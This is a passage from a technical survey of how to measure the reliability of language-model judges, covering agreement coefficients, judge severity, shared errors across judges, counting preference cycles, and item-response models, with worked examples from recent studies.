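Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each with the same prompt, at a temperature of 0.6. On MT-Bench, where the judge chose the first model, the second or a tie, alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3. On SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary contradicts its source, the values were 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. Trials with up to ten runs gave similar results, as expected, because alpha measures the reliability of a single run.

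Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three MT-Bench runs on 61.3% of the conversations. When three verdicts are not unanimous, at least two of the three pairs differ, so any two runs disagreed on average on at least 25.8% of the conversations. The prompt was the same in every run, so a constant preference for one position could have raised or lowered alpha. Such a preference can make verdicts repeat more often, which raises alpha, but it can also skew them towards one label, which raises the agreement expected by chance and so lowers alpha. A judge can have this preference and still repeat its verdicts consistently, as the position-biased judges of Norman and colleagues show.

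Alpha can be low even when few scores change, if nearly all the items get the same score. This may explain the results on SummEval, where judges score summaries from 1 to 5 and all three models had very low alphas for fluency. Modern summaries are mostly grammatical, so most of them could get the same fluency score. Haldar and Hockenmaier instead take the low alphas as a sign that reliability depends heavily on which quality is being scored.

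The researchers also had human labels for SummaC, so they could measure how accuracy changes when the judge stops sampling and always returns the same verdict. They conclude that this hurts performance, but accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. Taking a majority vote over three runs had a larger effect, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run.

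People judging MT-Bench had an alpha of 0.48, so Qwen3 agreed with itself only slightly more than different people agreed with each other. The people matched the majority human vote 83% of the time. That figure is much higher partly because it isn't corrected for chance and partly because it compares people with a majority instead of with each other.

### Different judges with different standards

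When the verdicts come from different judges, the coefficient mixes each judge's random noise with differences in their standards. Suppose a lenient judge passes 90 of 100 answers and a strict one passes 60, all of which the lenient judge also passed. Each judge always gives the same verdict when it sees the same answer again. They agree on 70 answers, and kappa is 0.29, the same as in the skewed example, where random noise caused every disagreement. Here, every disagreement comes from the difference in standards.

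Correlations hide some of this difference. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on judges and evaluators and found that many report several coefficients. For two-way verdicts, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall tau-b correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews coefficient are all equal. Kappa has the same value when both raters pass the same number of items and is closer to zero otherwise. For the lenient and strict judges, phi is 0.41 and kappa is 0.29 because their pass rates differ. Alpha is lower still, at 0.20, because it uses one pooled pass rate for both judges and counts their difference in severity entirely as disagreement.

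With numerical scores, too, alpha counts a judge's severity as error. *krippendorffsalpha*, an article on software for computing the coefficient, builds alpha from a model in which each score is an overall mean plus an item effect plus an error, with no term for the judge.

Krippendorff addressed this in 1970 by proposing separate measures of systematic and random disagreement for interval data, meaning scores whose differences have a fixed meaning. In *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008), he extended them to unordered labels. The idea is easiest to see with two judges. If *d* is the difference between their scores for an answer, then

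mean of *d*² = (mean of *d*)² + variance of *d*

Suppose one judge averages 7.5 and the other 6.5, and their mean squared difference is 1.6. The one-point gap between their averages accounts for 1.0 of that, and adding a point to every score from the stricter judge would remove it. The other 0.6 comes from how much the gap between their scores varies from answer to answer.

The "systematic" term covers only regular differences between the judges, so a bias they share cancels out of *d*. The "random" term includes more than random noise. If one judge scores short answers higher and the other scores detailed answers higher, their scores can differ irregularly even if each judge would repeat its own scores exactly. An evaluator has to rerun each judge to find out how much of the 0.6 would change on repetition.

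A quicker check for severity is to compare alpha with rank correlation, since judges who differ only in severity still rank the answers alike. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, had three judges score 200 answers on each of several metrics. Alpha was only 0.42 on one metric. The rank correlations were nearly identical to the alphas, so the judges did not differ just in severity.

### Shared errors and the effective number of votes

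Krippendorff ranks three kinds of evidence about coded data in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, a guide to agreement statistics in a text-analysis program. A coder's agreement with itself is the weakest, agreement between coders is stronger, and agreement with a trusted standard is the strongest. Since trusted standards are rarely available, he recommends relying on agreement between coders.

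Many studies of language models reason similarly. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal writing, found that four judges ranked the tested models almost identically and suggests that the judges were responding to real differences in quality. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) treats raw agreement of 89% and 92% among three judges as confirmation that its evaluation is reliable. Two of those judges were Llama 4 models, and the third, GPT-4o-mini, had also written the answers.

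Agreement between judges is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two judges are each right on 70% of two-way verdicts and their errors are independent, they agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If they make exactly the same errors, they agree every time but are still right on only 70%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far nine judges from seven model families share their errors. The main test used 1,000 items from a dataset in which a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. Kohli scored each judge 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer on every item. The phi correlation between two judges' scores averaged 0.391 across all 36 pairs.

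The effective number of votes follows from a standard result about averages. The average of *k* votes with equal variance σ² and an average correlation φ has variance σ²[1 + (*k* − 1)φ]/*k*. The average of *n* independent votes has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

Nine judges give 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. More judges of the same kind could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

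The nine judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the errors had been independent. Judges from different companies were only slightly less correlated, with an average correlation of 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.94.

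Some of the shared errors may not be errors, because at least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. When people are divided, nine judges that side with the minority are not clearly wrong. This probably inflates the 9.1% figure, but it does not explain the overall result. The effective number was still only 2.67 on those 179 clearer items, and 1.99 on a pairwise test with fixed correct answers.

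Kohli needed correct labels to compute any of this, because the verdicts alone do not show which ones are wrong. Alpha would not have revealed the problem either. It was 0.55 on the main dataset and 0.55 and 0.58 on two others, while the majority vote was 72%, 78% and 89% accurate. Krippendorff's preference for agreement between coders is therefore harder to justify for language models than for people, unless the evaluator has reason to think the models fail on different items.

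Disagreement is more informative. If one of two answers is better and two judges choose different ones, one judge must be wrong. The judges' average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate, so judges that disagree on 30% of pairs have an average error rate of at least 15%.

### The 0.8 threshold

Researchers often require an alpha of at least 0.8. *RECOM* (2026), for instance, reports alphas of 0.90 and 0.85 among three judges of answers to Reddit questions and notes that both exceed this threshold. The threshold comes from Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis. The 2004 edition calls 0.8 "customary" and 0.667 "the lowest conceivable limit" where tentative conclusions are acceptable (quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*). For kappa, many researchers use a 1977 scale by Landis and Koch, which *Whose Safety?* applies: 0.41 to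 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. A value of 0.65 is therefore substantial on Landis and Koch's scale but below Krippendorff's lowest limit.

These cut-offs are conventions, and how much disagreement they allow depends on the share of verdicts that are passes. With an alpha of 0.8, two runs can disagree on 10% of answers if half the verdicts are passes, but on only about 2% if 94% are passes.

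The value an evaluator needs also depends on how the scores will be used. The 0.8 convention applies to individual labels, but an evaluator can average several runs. If we treat alpha as the correlation between single runs and use the formula for omega from the previous section, Qwen3's 0.56 on MT-Bench would rise above 0.8 with four runs, while Llama 3.1's 0.27 would need twelve. Averaging would not reduce errors that repeat in every run or that several judges share. Artstein (2017), writing about human annotation, advises researchers to use agreement studies to explore patterns in their data, not only to accept or reject a labelling scheme. An evaluator could similarly check whether a judge's disagreements cluster in one label or one type of question, which a single coefficient cannot show.

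## Counting cycles in pairwise preferences

Reruns and agreement coefficients both need at least two verdicts on the same item, but a judge that compares several answers in pairs can contradict itself in a single run. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking of the three answers fits its verdicts. Statisticians call this a cycle or circular triad. If the answers have a correct ranking, at least one of the three verdicts must be wrong, and the evaluator can tell without a gold label or a second judge.

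Caching and greedy decoding can make reruns look perfectly consistent, but they don't hide cycles, because each comparison in a cycle is a different request. If verdicts never form cycles, a sorting algorithm can rank *N* texts with about *N* log *N* comparisons. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, note that cycles raise the number to the order of *N*². For 100 texts, that means comparing all 4,950 pairs instead of roughly 660.

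Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, proposed counting cycles to check whether a human judge was reliable. Iida (2009), in *The number of circular triads in a pairwise comparison matrix*, traces the method to sensory tests, in which people pick the object they prefer from each pair.

### The coefficient of consistency

Suppose a judge compares every pair among *n* answers once, with no ties, and answer *i* wins *s*ᵢ of its comparisons. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The number of cycles is

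*T* = C(*n*, 3) − Σ C(*s*ᵢ, 2)

The first term is the number of triples. In any triple that isn't a cycle, exactly one answer beats the other two. An answer with *s* wins does this in C(*s*, 2) triples, so the sum counts the triples that aren't cycles. Subtracting it from the first term gives the number of cycles, so the evaluator can compute that number from the win totals alone.

The largest possible number of cycles, *T*ₘₐₓ, is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 when *n* is odd and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 when *n* is even. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency, zeta, is

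ζ = 1 − *T* / *T*ₘₐₓ

It is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible.

If five answers have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, the number of transitive triples is 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7. There are 10 triples in total, so the other 3 are cycles. Five answers can produce at most 5 cycles, so zeta is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

A single verdict can produce these totals. Suppose the judge's verdicts follow the order A, B, C, D, E, except that E beats A. Since A beats B, C and D, and each of them beats E, that one verdict creates all three cycles. If the judge had reversed only A and B, there would be no cycles, because B, A, C, D, E is also a ranking. Zeta therefore depends on how far apart the misjudged answers are in the ranking, as well as on how many verdicts are wrong.

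Zeta also depends heavily on the number of answers. A judge that tosses a coin for each verdict makes a quarter of triples cyclic on average, because two of the eight outcomes for a triple are cycles. Its average zeta is 3/(*n* + 1) for odd *n* and 3/(*n* + 2) for even *n*, which is 0.5 for five answers and about 0.03 for a hundred. A zeta of 0.4 is therefore slightly worse than chance with five answers and far better than chance with a hundred.

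With only five answers, even a perfect zeta is weak evidence that a judge is consistent. There are 120 possible rankings and 1,024 possible sets of pairwise verdicts, so a judge that flips a coin for each pair produces no cycles about 12% of the time. With seven answers, the chance falls to 0.24%.

The cycle rate *r*, the share of triples that are cyclic, is easier to compare between studies. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, write zeta as

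ζ = 1 − *r* × C(*n*, 3) / *T*ₘₐₓ

The multiplier of *r* is 2 for five answers and 3.6 for thirty, and approaches 4 as *n* grows. A cycle rate of 5% gives a zeta of 0.90 with five answers, 0.82 with thirty and just over 0.80 with several hundred. The limiting value, 1 − 4*r*, is one minus the ratio of observed cycles to those expected from coin flips, so it has the same form as Krippendorff's alpha.

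### From cycles to noise

Under simple assumptions, the cycle rate gives the judge's error rate. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and each verdict departs from it independently with probability *e*. The verdicts form a cycle in two cases:

- The judge gets A against B and B against C right but wrongly prefers C to A, which has probability (1 − *e*)²*e*.
- The judge gets A against B and B against C wrong but correctly prefers A to C, which has probability *e*²(1 − *e*).

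The sum is *e*(1 − *e*)[(1 − *e*) + *e*], so

*r* = *e*(1 − *e*)

Two calls on the same pair disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so the cycle rate is half the rerun disagreement rate. If *e* is 10%, 9% of triples are cyclic and 18% of repeated calls disagree. With many answers, zeta approaches 1 − 4*e*(1 − *e*), or (1 − 2*e*)². Krippendorff's alpha over reruns has the same value in this model if the evaluator assigns the letters A and B at random. Neither zeta nor rerun agreement can distinguish a judge that gets every pair backwards from one that gets every pair right.

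The derivation assumes that the departures change from call to call. A judge at temperature 0 might misjudge the same scattered pairs every time, producing cycles but no rerun disagreement. A cycle rate well above half the rerun disagreement therefore suggests that some departures are stable.

Equal error rates are also unrealistic, since a judge is more likely to confuse two similar answers than a very good one and a very bad one. Researchers suspected the same of people: *Intransivity on paired-comparisons instruments*, a study of human choices, notes earlier work that linked cycles to the distance between the items. If the error rates on the three pairs are *q*₁ for A against B, *q*₂ for B against C and *q*₃ for A against C, the probability of a cycle becomes

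(1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)*q*₃ + *q*₁*q*₂(1 − *q*₃)

The Bradley–Terry model, a common way to model the effect of distance, gives each answer a strength and makes the probability of a win depend on the difference in strength. If the judge errs on 30% of verdicts for each of the two neighbouring pairs, its error rate for the distant pair under this model is about 15.5%. The cycle rate is then 15.2%, while half the average rerun disagreement is 18.4%. In this model the cycle rate is always below half the rerun disagreement unless every verdict is a coin flip. An evaluator who converts cycles into noise with the simple formula will therefore underestimate the noise.

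Adding easy comparisons makes the underestimate worse. Pokharel and colleagues analyse a Bradley–Terry model with *n* equally spaced answers. Nearly all cycles come from close neighbours, so the number of cycles grows in proportion to *n* while the number of triples grows with *n*³. The cycle rate therefore falls roughly as 1/*n*² and zeta approaches 1, although the judge is no better at telling neighbours apart. In one of their simulations with 30 answers, zeta was about 0.86 even though the judge put neighbouring answers in the wrong order 43% of the time.

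With real judges, they found that the cycle rate stayed roughly constant as they included more items, and inferred that the noise of language-model judges doesn't depend on distance as it does in the Bradley–Terry model. But they varied the number of items by drawing random subsets from a fixed pool. A random subset has, on average, the same mix of close and distant triples as the whole pool, so its expected cycle rate is the same however noise depends on distance. The constant rate is therefore a result of the sampling and isn't evidence against the Bradley–Terry model.

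### Estimating zeta from incomplete comparisons

The win-total formula needs a verdict on every pair, which becomes expensive with hundreds of items. Pokharel and colleagues instead estimate zeta from a random sample of pairs. They find all the triples whose three pairs are in the sample, calculate the share that are cyclic, and apply the usual multiplier:

ζ̂ = 1 − (*T*ₒᵦₛ / *M*) × C(*n*, 3) / *T*ₘₐₓ

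Here *M* is the number of complete triples and *T*ₒᵦₛ is the number of complete triples that are cycles. If each pair enters the sample with probability *p*, a triple is complete with probability *p*³. With 325 items and *p* = 0.4, the judge gives about 21,000 verdicts instead of 52,650. Only 6.4% of triples are complete, but that is still more than 360,000. With 30 items and *p* = 0.2, only about 32 triples would be complete.

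The estimate is unbiased because the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the verdicts. An evaluator who mostly compared answers of similar quality would oversample difficult triples and tend to underestimate zeta.

### Consistency within a run and stability between runs

A judge can produce few cycles and still be unreliable. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a method that picks a random ranking on each run and uses it to answer every comparison. It never produces a cycle, but its rankings change randomly from run to run. Conversely, a method can give the same cyclic verdicts on every run and always produce the same final ranking.

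To see whether this matters in practice, the researchers had three small open models decide who should get help first in two settings. One used the records of people seeking homeless services in St. Louis, in separate datasets for single adults, families and young people. The other used 500 visits to a Boston emergency department. The models judged a random 40% of the pairs in each dataset, and the researchers turned the verdicts into a ranking. They then repeated the process with a new sample of pairs and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

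| Dataset | Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | Zeta | 0.867 | 0.793 | 0.815 |
| | Tau between runs | 0.880 | 0.930 | 0.885 |
| Young people | Zeta | 0.917 | 0.839 | 0.851 |
| | Tau between runs | 0.923 | 0.925 | 0.887 |
| Emergency patients | Zeta | 0.900 | 0.819 | 0.839 |
| | Tau between runs | 0.895 | 0.897 | 0.896 |

Llama clearly had the highest zeta, and so the fewest cycles, on all four datasets. Qwen had the most stable rankings, with a lead that was clear for families but only about 0.001 for young people and emergency patients. Each tau comes from a single pair of runs. These results show that a judge with more cycles can produce rankings at least as stable as those of a judge with fewer, but they are much weaker evidence that Qwen is generally the more stable judge.

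Tau also reflects the choice of pairs as well as the judge's noise, because the two runs used different pairs. In the simulation with 30 answers, Pokharel and colleagues drew repeated samples from one fixed set of verdicts. Although no verdict changed, tau between the resulting rankings was only about 0.55 with 20% of the pairs, compared with 1 with all of them.

The recommended procedure is to compare every pair in a small set first and calculate zeta. If zeta is high but the rankings are unstable, the evaluator should collect more comparisons. If zeta is low, extra data can still help when the cycles come from random noise, although the paper warns that no amount of it will fix the problem. A judge that errs independently on 20% of calls makes 16% of triples cyclic, but taking a majority vote over five calls for each pair reduces this to about 5.5%.

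Some of the cycles may have come from the experimental procedure rather than the judges' preferences. The decision line in a model's output sometimes named one person while the explanation supported the other, so the researchers used another language model to extract the final choice, and it may have made errors. They also randomised the order of the two people in each comparison, so position bias could create cycles.

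### Published cycle rates

With hundreds of items, the zetas in the table correspond to cycle rates of about 2% to 5%. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three judges on long answers to questions, many of them from Reddit and Stack Exchange. The cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, but 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three ran at temperature 0, and each verdict was the majority of three calls, which should have removed some of the random noise.

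These rates are not directly comparable with the 25% expected from coin flips, because Jahan and colleagues leave out some triples. They classify a triple as "not testable" if one answer wins both of its comparisons, because the third verdict then can't create a cycle. Such triples are evidence of consistency, so excluding them raises the cycle rate. For a judge with little noise, an answer chosen in advance wins both its comparisons in about a third of triples, so excluding those would raise the rate by about half.

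The SAGE benchmark, from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measures incoherence differently. Thirteen judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions, seeing every pair in both orders, so each judge gave 30 verdicts per question. The score is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. On the harder test set, where all six answers came from the same model, the average was 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6.7 for GPT-5 Chat and 8.9 for Llama 3.1 8B.

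If the correct verdicts form a ranking, this number is a lower bound on the judge's errors. On average, then, at least 4.1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 verdicts (14%) must be wrong. The number of cycles is not a lower bound, because one wrong verdict can create several cycles, as in the example with five answers.

Most of this incoherence comes from judges changing their preference when the two answers swap places, rather than from cycles. Each time a judge does this, at least one of the two verdicts has to change. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 25% of the 15 pairs, which accounts for 3.75 of its 4.1 changes per question. For the other judges, inconsistent pairs account for all but 0.2 to 0.9 changes per question. That doesn't show that cycles are rare, because the calculation can resolve an inconsistent pair in whichever direction avoids a cycle. A single run in one order could contain many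 more cycles.

SAGE also tests whether incoherence predicts accuracy, using 599 questions with gold labels. Across the thirteen judges, the rank correlation between the number of changes and the error rate was 0.88. The share of inconsistent pairs correlated slightly more strongly with the error rate, at 0.89, so checking for a full ranking predicted errors no better than the simpler measure. Both correlations may arise largely because weak models are worse in general.

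Twenty graduate students also judged 50 of the questions, and their judgments needed an average of 6.5 changes on the harder set, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students, so the human figure includes disagreement between people, while each model was compared only with itself.

### Biases that produce no cycles

A judge that always prefers the longer answer has a zeta of 1. If A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C, so the verdicts always fit a ranking. The same is true of any rule that gives each answer a single score and picks the higher one, whether the score reflects accuracy, politeness or the number of bullet points. A judge that settles close calls by length could have fewer cycles than one that tries to weigh the answers' merits. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect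 a perfectly consistent bias.

Position bias can produce many cycles or none, depending on how the evaluator orders the answers. A judge that always picks the first answer has no cycles if the evaluator always shows A before B and C, and B before C. If the evaluator randomises the order for each comparison, a quarter of the judge's triples are cyclic.

A judge's coherence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Among the judges that Jahan and colleagues tested, GPT-4o had less than a third as many cycles as Gemini 2.5 Flash but matched human preferences only slightly more often, on 69.4% of pairs compared with 68.3%. When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it tended to prefer longer answers, choosing the longer one 248 times and the shorter one 171 times. Llama 4 Scout had more than twice GPT-4o's cycle rate, but its disagreements were more evenly split, with 232 longer choices and 199 shorter ones.

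## Item-response models of judges

A judge's pointwise score depends on how the judge uses its scale as well as on how good the answer is. Flip rates, agreement coefficients and cycle counts use the judge's verdicts as given, without separating the two. Suppose a lenient judge gives answer X an 8 and a strict judge gives answer Y a 6. If both judges also scored the same ten other answers, and the lenient judge's scores for those were 3 points higher on average, then Y is probably the better answer.

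Item-response models make this kind of correction systematically. They jointly estimate a hidden quality for each answer and the scoring habits of each judge, using only the scores. This helps most when different judges score different answers, because an answer's raw average then depends on which judges scored it. The models can also distinguish kinds of disagreement that kappa can't. In the earlier examples, kappa was 0.29 both for a judge that disagreed with itself at random and for a lenient judge paired with a strict one. An item-response model would attribute the second kind of disagreement to a difference in severity.

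### From exam questions to judges

Item-response theory comes from educational testing, where a student's mark depends on the student's ability and on how hard the questions were. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each student an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / [1 + e^−(θ − *b*)]

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%. The Bradley–Terry model from the previous section has the same form, but it compares two answers instead of a student and a question.

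When researchers apply item-response theory to judging, the answer replaces the student, and the answer's quality replaces the student's ability. A judge, a prompt version or a scoring criterion can replace the question. A strict judge is like a hard question because few answers get a high mark from it.

### The graded response model

Judges usually give scores on a scale instead of marking answers right or wrong. The graded response model, which Samejima published in 1969, handles such ordered scores. If *Y* is the score, the probability that it is at least *k* is

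P(*Y* ≥ *k*) = 1 / [1 + e^−α(θ − βₖ)]

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's score as the result of a hidden impression, which equals the answer's quality θ plus a random error. The judge gives a score of *k* or more when this impression exceeds the threshold βₖ. An answer of quality βₖ therefore has an even chance of scoring *k* or more, and a strict judge has high thresholds. The discrimination α measures how sharply scores respond to quality. The random error has variance π²/(3α²), so a judge with low discrimination is noisy.

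Suppose a judge with a discrimination of 2 has thresholds of −0.5 for a score of 4 and 1 for a score of 5, and it scores an answer of quality 0.5. The judge gives at least a 4 with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), or 88%, and a 5 with probability 27%, so it gives exactly a 4 with probability 61%.

Raising both thresholds by 1 makes the judge stricter, and the chance of a score of at least 4 falls from 88% to 50%. Lowering the discrimination to 0.5 instead makes the judge noisier, so that it gives a 3 or less about 38% of the time, a 4 only 18% and a 5 about 44%.

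*AGORA* (2026) uses this model to combine the scores of several judges. Each judge gets its own thresholds, so a 3 from a strict judge can indicate the same quality as a 4 from a lenient one. Judges with discrimination near zero have little influence on the result.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, gives severity a parameter of its own. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, write it as

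log [P(*Y* = *c* + 1) / P(*Y* = *c*)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the answer's quality, ρ is the judge's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion (such as fluency or factual consistency), and τ is the threshold between scores *c* and *c* + 1. All four are on the same scale, measured in logits (the natural logarithm of the odds).

Suppose an answer has quality 1.2, the judge's severity is 0.5, the criterion's difficulty is −0.3, which is fairly easy, and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is 0.2. Subtracting the last three values from the quality gives 0.8. If the judge gives either a 3 or a 4, the probability of a 4 is therefore 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. For a judge one logit more severe, it is 45%.

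The many-facet Rasch model has no discrimination parameter, so it assumes that all raters are equally consistent. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that this may be unrealistic. Generalised versions give each rater its own discrimination parameter. Their version also estimates how much a rater's severity varies from one subject to the next. The extra parameters require more data, and Mignemi et al. warn that small panels make it hard to generalise about raters as a population.

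### Severity, inconsistency and misfit

A strict judge gives consistently low scores, so the model predicts them well once it has estimated the judge's severity. An inconsistent judge gives some scores well above the model's predictions and others well below. If the model predicts that an answer will score 2.1 from a strict judge and 4.2 from a lenient one, a score of 2 is unremarkable from the strict judge but surprising from the lenient one.

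Two misfit statistics, outfit and infit, summarise how far a judge's scores differ from the fitted model's predictions. For each score, the model gives an expected value and a variance. Outfit is the average of the squared differences between actual and expected scores, each divided by that score's variance. Infit is the sum of the squared differences divided by the sum of the variances. Both are about 1 when a judge's scores vary as much as the model predicts, and a value of 1.5 means 50% more variation than predicted.

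A few very unexpected scores can raise outfit sharply, while infit is more sensitive to irregular scores where the outcome was uncertain. *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics* (Linacre and Wright, 1994) illustrates this with 16 exam questions arranged from easy to hard. A student who misses the easiest question, gets the next eight right and misses the rest has an outfit of 3.8 but an infit of 1.0. A comparable judge would score normally except for giving one excellent answer the lowest mark.

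Very low values are also a warning. A student who gets the eight easiest questions right and all the others wrong has an outfit of 0.3 and an infit of 0.5, because the answers are less random than the model predicts. Linacre's *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?* rates values from 0.5 to 1.5 as productive for measurement and warns that lower ones can make reliability look misleadingly high. Linacre's software help page *Diagnosing Misfit* lists collusion as a possible reason for apparent unanimity among human judges. Language models can produce the same pattern without colluding if they share errors, as Kohli's nine judges did.

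The range from 0.5 to 1.5 is a rule of thumb. *Detecting item misfit in Rasch models* notes that the range doesn't seem to be based on simulations, and cites a 2020 study in which the appropriate limits varied with sample size.

Misfit can also occur without random noise. The models above assume all judges rank answers along a single line (mixtures of rankings relax this), and judges with different priorities violate that assumption even if they repeat every score exactly.

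### Four versions of one prompt

Choi and colleagues apply the graded response model to one judge at a time, treating different versions of a prompt as the exam questions. They tested seven judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Qwen3 models and two Llama 4 models. Each judge received the original prompt and three altered versions, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. The judges scored summaries, dialogue, chatbot answers and generated images on 20 criteria, all at temperature 0. The model assumes that each answer has one hidden quality, which is the same across the four versions, and that each version has its own discrimination and thresholds.

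The first phase of the analysis needs no human scores and produces two measures. For prompt consistency, the researchers take one version of the prompt, group the answers by the score they received, and compute the variance of hidden quality within each group. Averaging over the groups gives one number per version, *V*. Then

*C*ᵥ = standard deviation of *V* across versions / mean of *V*

The researchers accept *C*ᵥ values up to 0.10. If *V* is 0.4 for three versions and 0.6 for the fourth, *C*ᵥ is about 0.2, twice the limit.

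The second measure, marginal reliability, is the share of the spread in estimated quality that isn't estimation error:

reliability = variance of the quality estimates / (variance of the quality estimates + average error variance)

Choi and colleagues accept values of at least 0.7. They interpret a high *C*ᵥ with acceptable reliability as sensitivity to the prompt, and low reliability as a fundamental limitation of the judge.

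No judge met both limits on every criterion. For the summaries, 9 of the 28 combinations of judge and criterion met both, and for the images none did. The image judges had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, but their *C*ᵥ ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, and Gemini's was at least 1.00 on all six image criteria.

Larger models were not always less sensitive to the prompt on text tasks, although the paper describes them as consistently so. GPT-4o had a *C*ᵥ of 0.06 for the fluency of summaries, against 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini. For coherence, GPT-4o had the higher value, 0.29 against 0.06. Adding detailed definitions of the criteria to the dialogue prompt generally lowered *C*ᵥ.

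*C*ᵥ compares how tightly each version's scores group the answers, so four equally noisy versions would have similar values of *V* and a *C*ᵥ near zero even if their scores differed. Marginal reliability should be low for such a judge. The smaller Qwen3 model had an excellent *C*ᵥ of 0.03 when judging whether dialogue was understandable, but its reliability was only 0.53.

The second phase needs human scores. It estimates the answers' hidden qualities from a judge's scores and from people's scores, then compares the gap between the best- and worst-rated answers and the overall distribution. The gap was wider for the judges than for people in nearly every case. On the image tasks, the judges' scores had almost no correlation with human scores, although their marginal reliability was at least 0.80.

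Choi and colleagues estimate hidden quality from the judge's own scores, so a judge can have high reliability and almost no validity. A bias that appears under all four versions of the prompt becomes part of what they call "genuine" quality. They acknowledge that the model doesn't explicitly account for position bias, a preference for long answers or a preference for the judge's own writing.

### Reliability depends on the spread of the answers

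Like Krippendorff's alpha, marginal reliability depends on which answers the judge scores. Suppose a judge's error variance is 0.3. If the variance of quality among the answers is 1, reliability is 1/1.3, or 0.77, which is above the 0.7 limit. If the answers are more alike and the variance is 0.25, reliability is 0.25/0.55, or 0.45, which is below the limit even though the judge's error hasn't changed.

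Choi and colleagues put every fit on a standard scale by assuming that quality has a variance of 1, but this doesn't solve the problem. Rescaling the second set multiplies both variances by four, to 1 and 1.2, so the ratio 1/(1 + 1.2) is still 0.45.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects to the 0.7 limit for this reason. Choi and colleagues write that a judge with low reliability "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu replies that measured reliability also depends on the spread of the answers. In Zhu's simulation, a related coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed fixed. Zhu accepts that varying the prompt reveals something about the judge, but a ratio built from that information still depends on the answers. An evaluator should therefore report the spread of the answers next to any reliability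 coefficient.

Choi and colleagues' results support the objection. All seven judges had a reliability between 0.34 and 0.53 when judging whether dialogue was understandable. The more plausible explanation is that nearly all the dialogue was understandable and a yes/no score carries little information, since models from four companies are unlikely to all lack this ability. The scale clearly affects reliability, as GPT-4o's rose from 0.57 to 0.95 when the researchers replaced a three-point scale for naturalness with a five-point one.

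Small differences in how much the answers vary in quality can decide whether a judge passes. GPT-4o-mini had a reliability of 0.67 for the helpfulness of chatbot answers, just below the limit. If the variance in quality had been 20% larger and the error variance the same, its reliability would have been about 0.71, which would have passed. Comparing judges on the same answers avoids this problem, and GPT-4o had a reliability of 0.84 on the same answers.

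The number of prompt versions also matters, since each estimate of quality combines four scores. By the formula for omega given earlier, if four equally good versions together have a reliability of 0.7, the correlation between any two of them is only about 0.37. This conversion is rough, because the graded response model isn't linear.

### Severity in essays, summaries and hate speech

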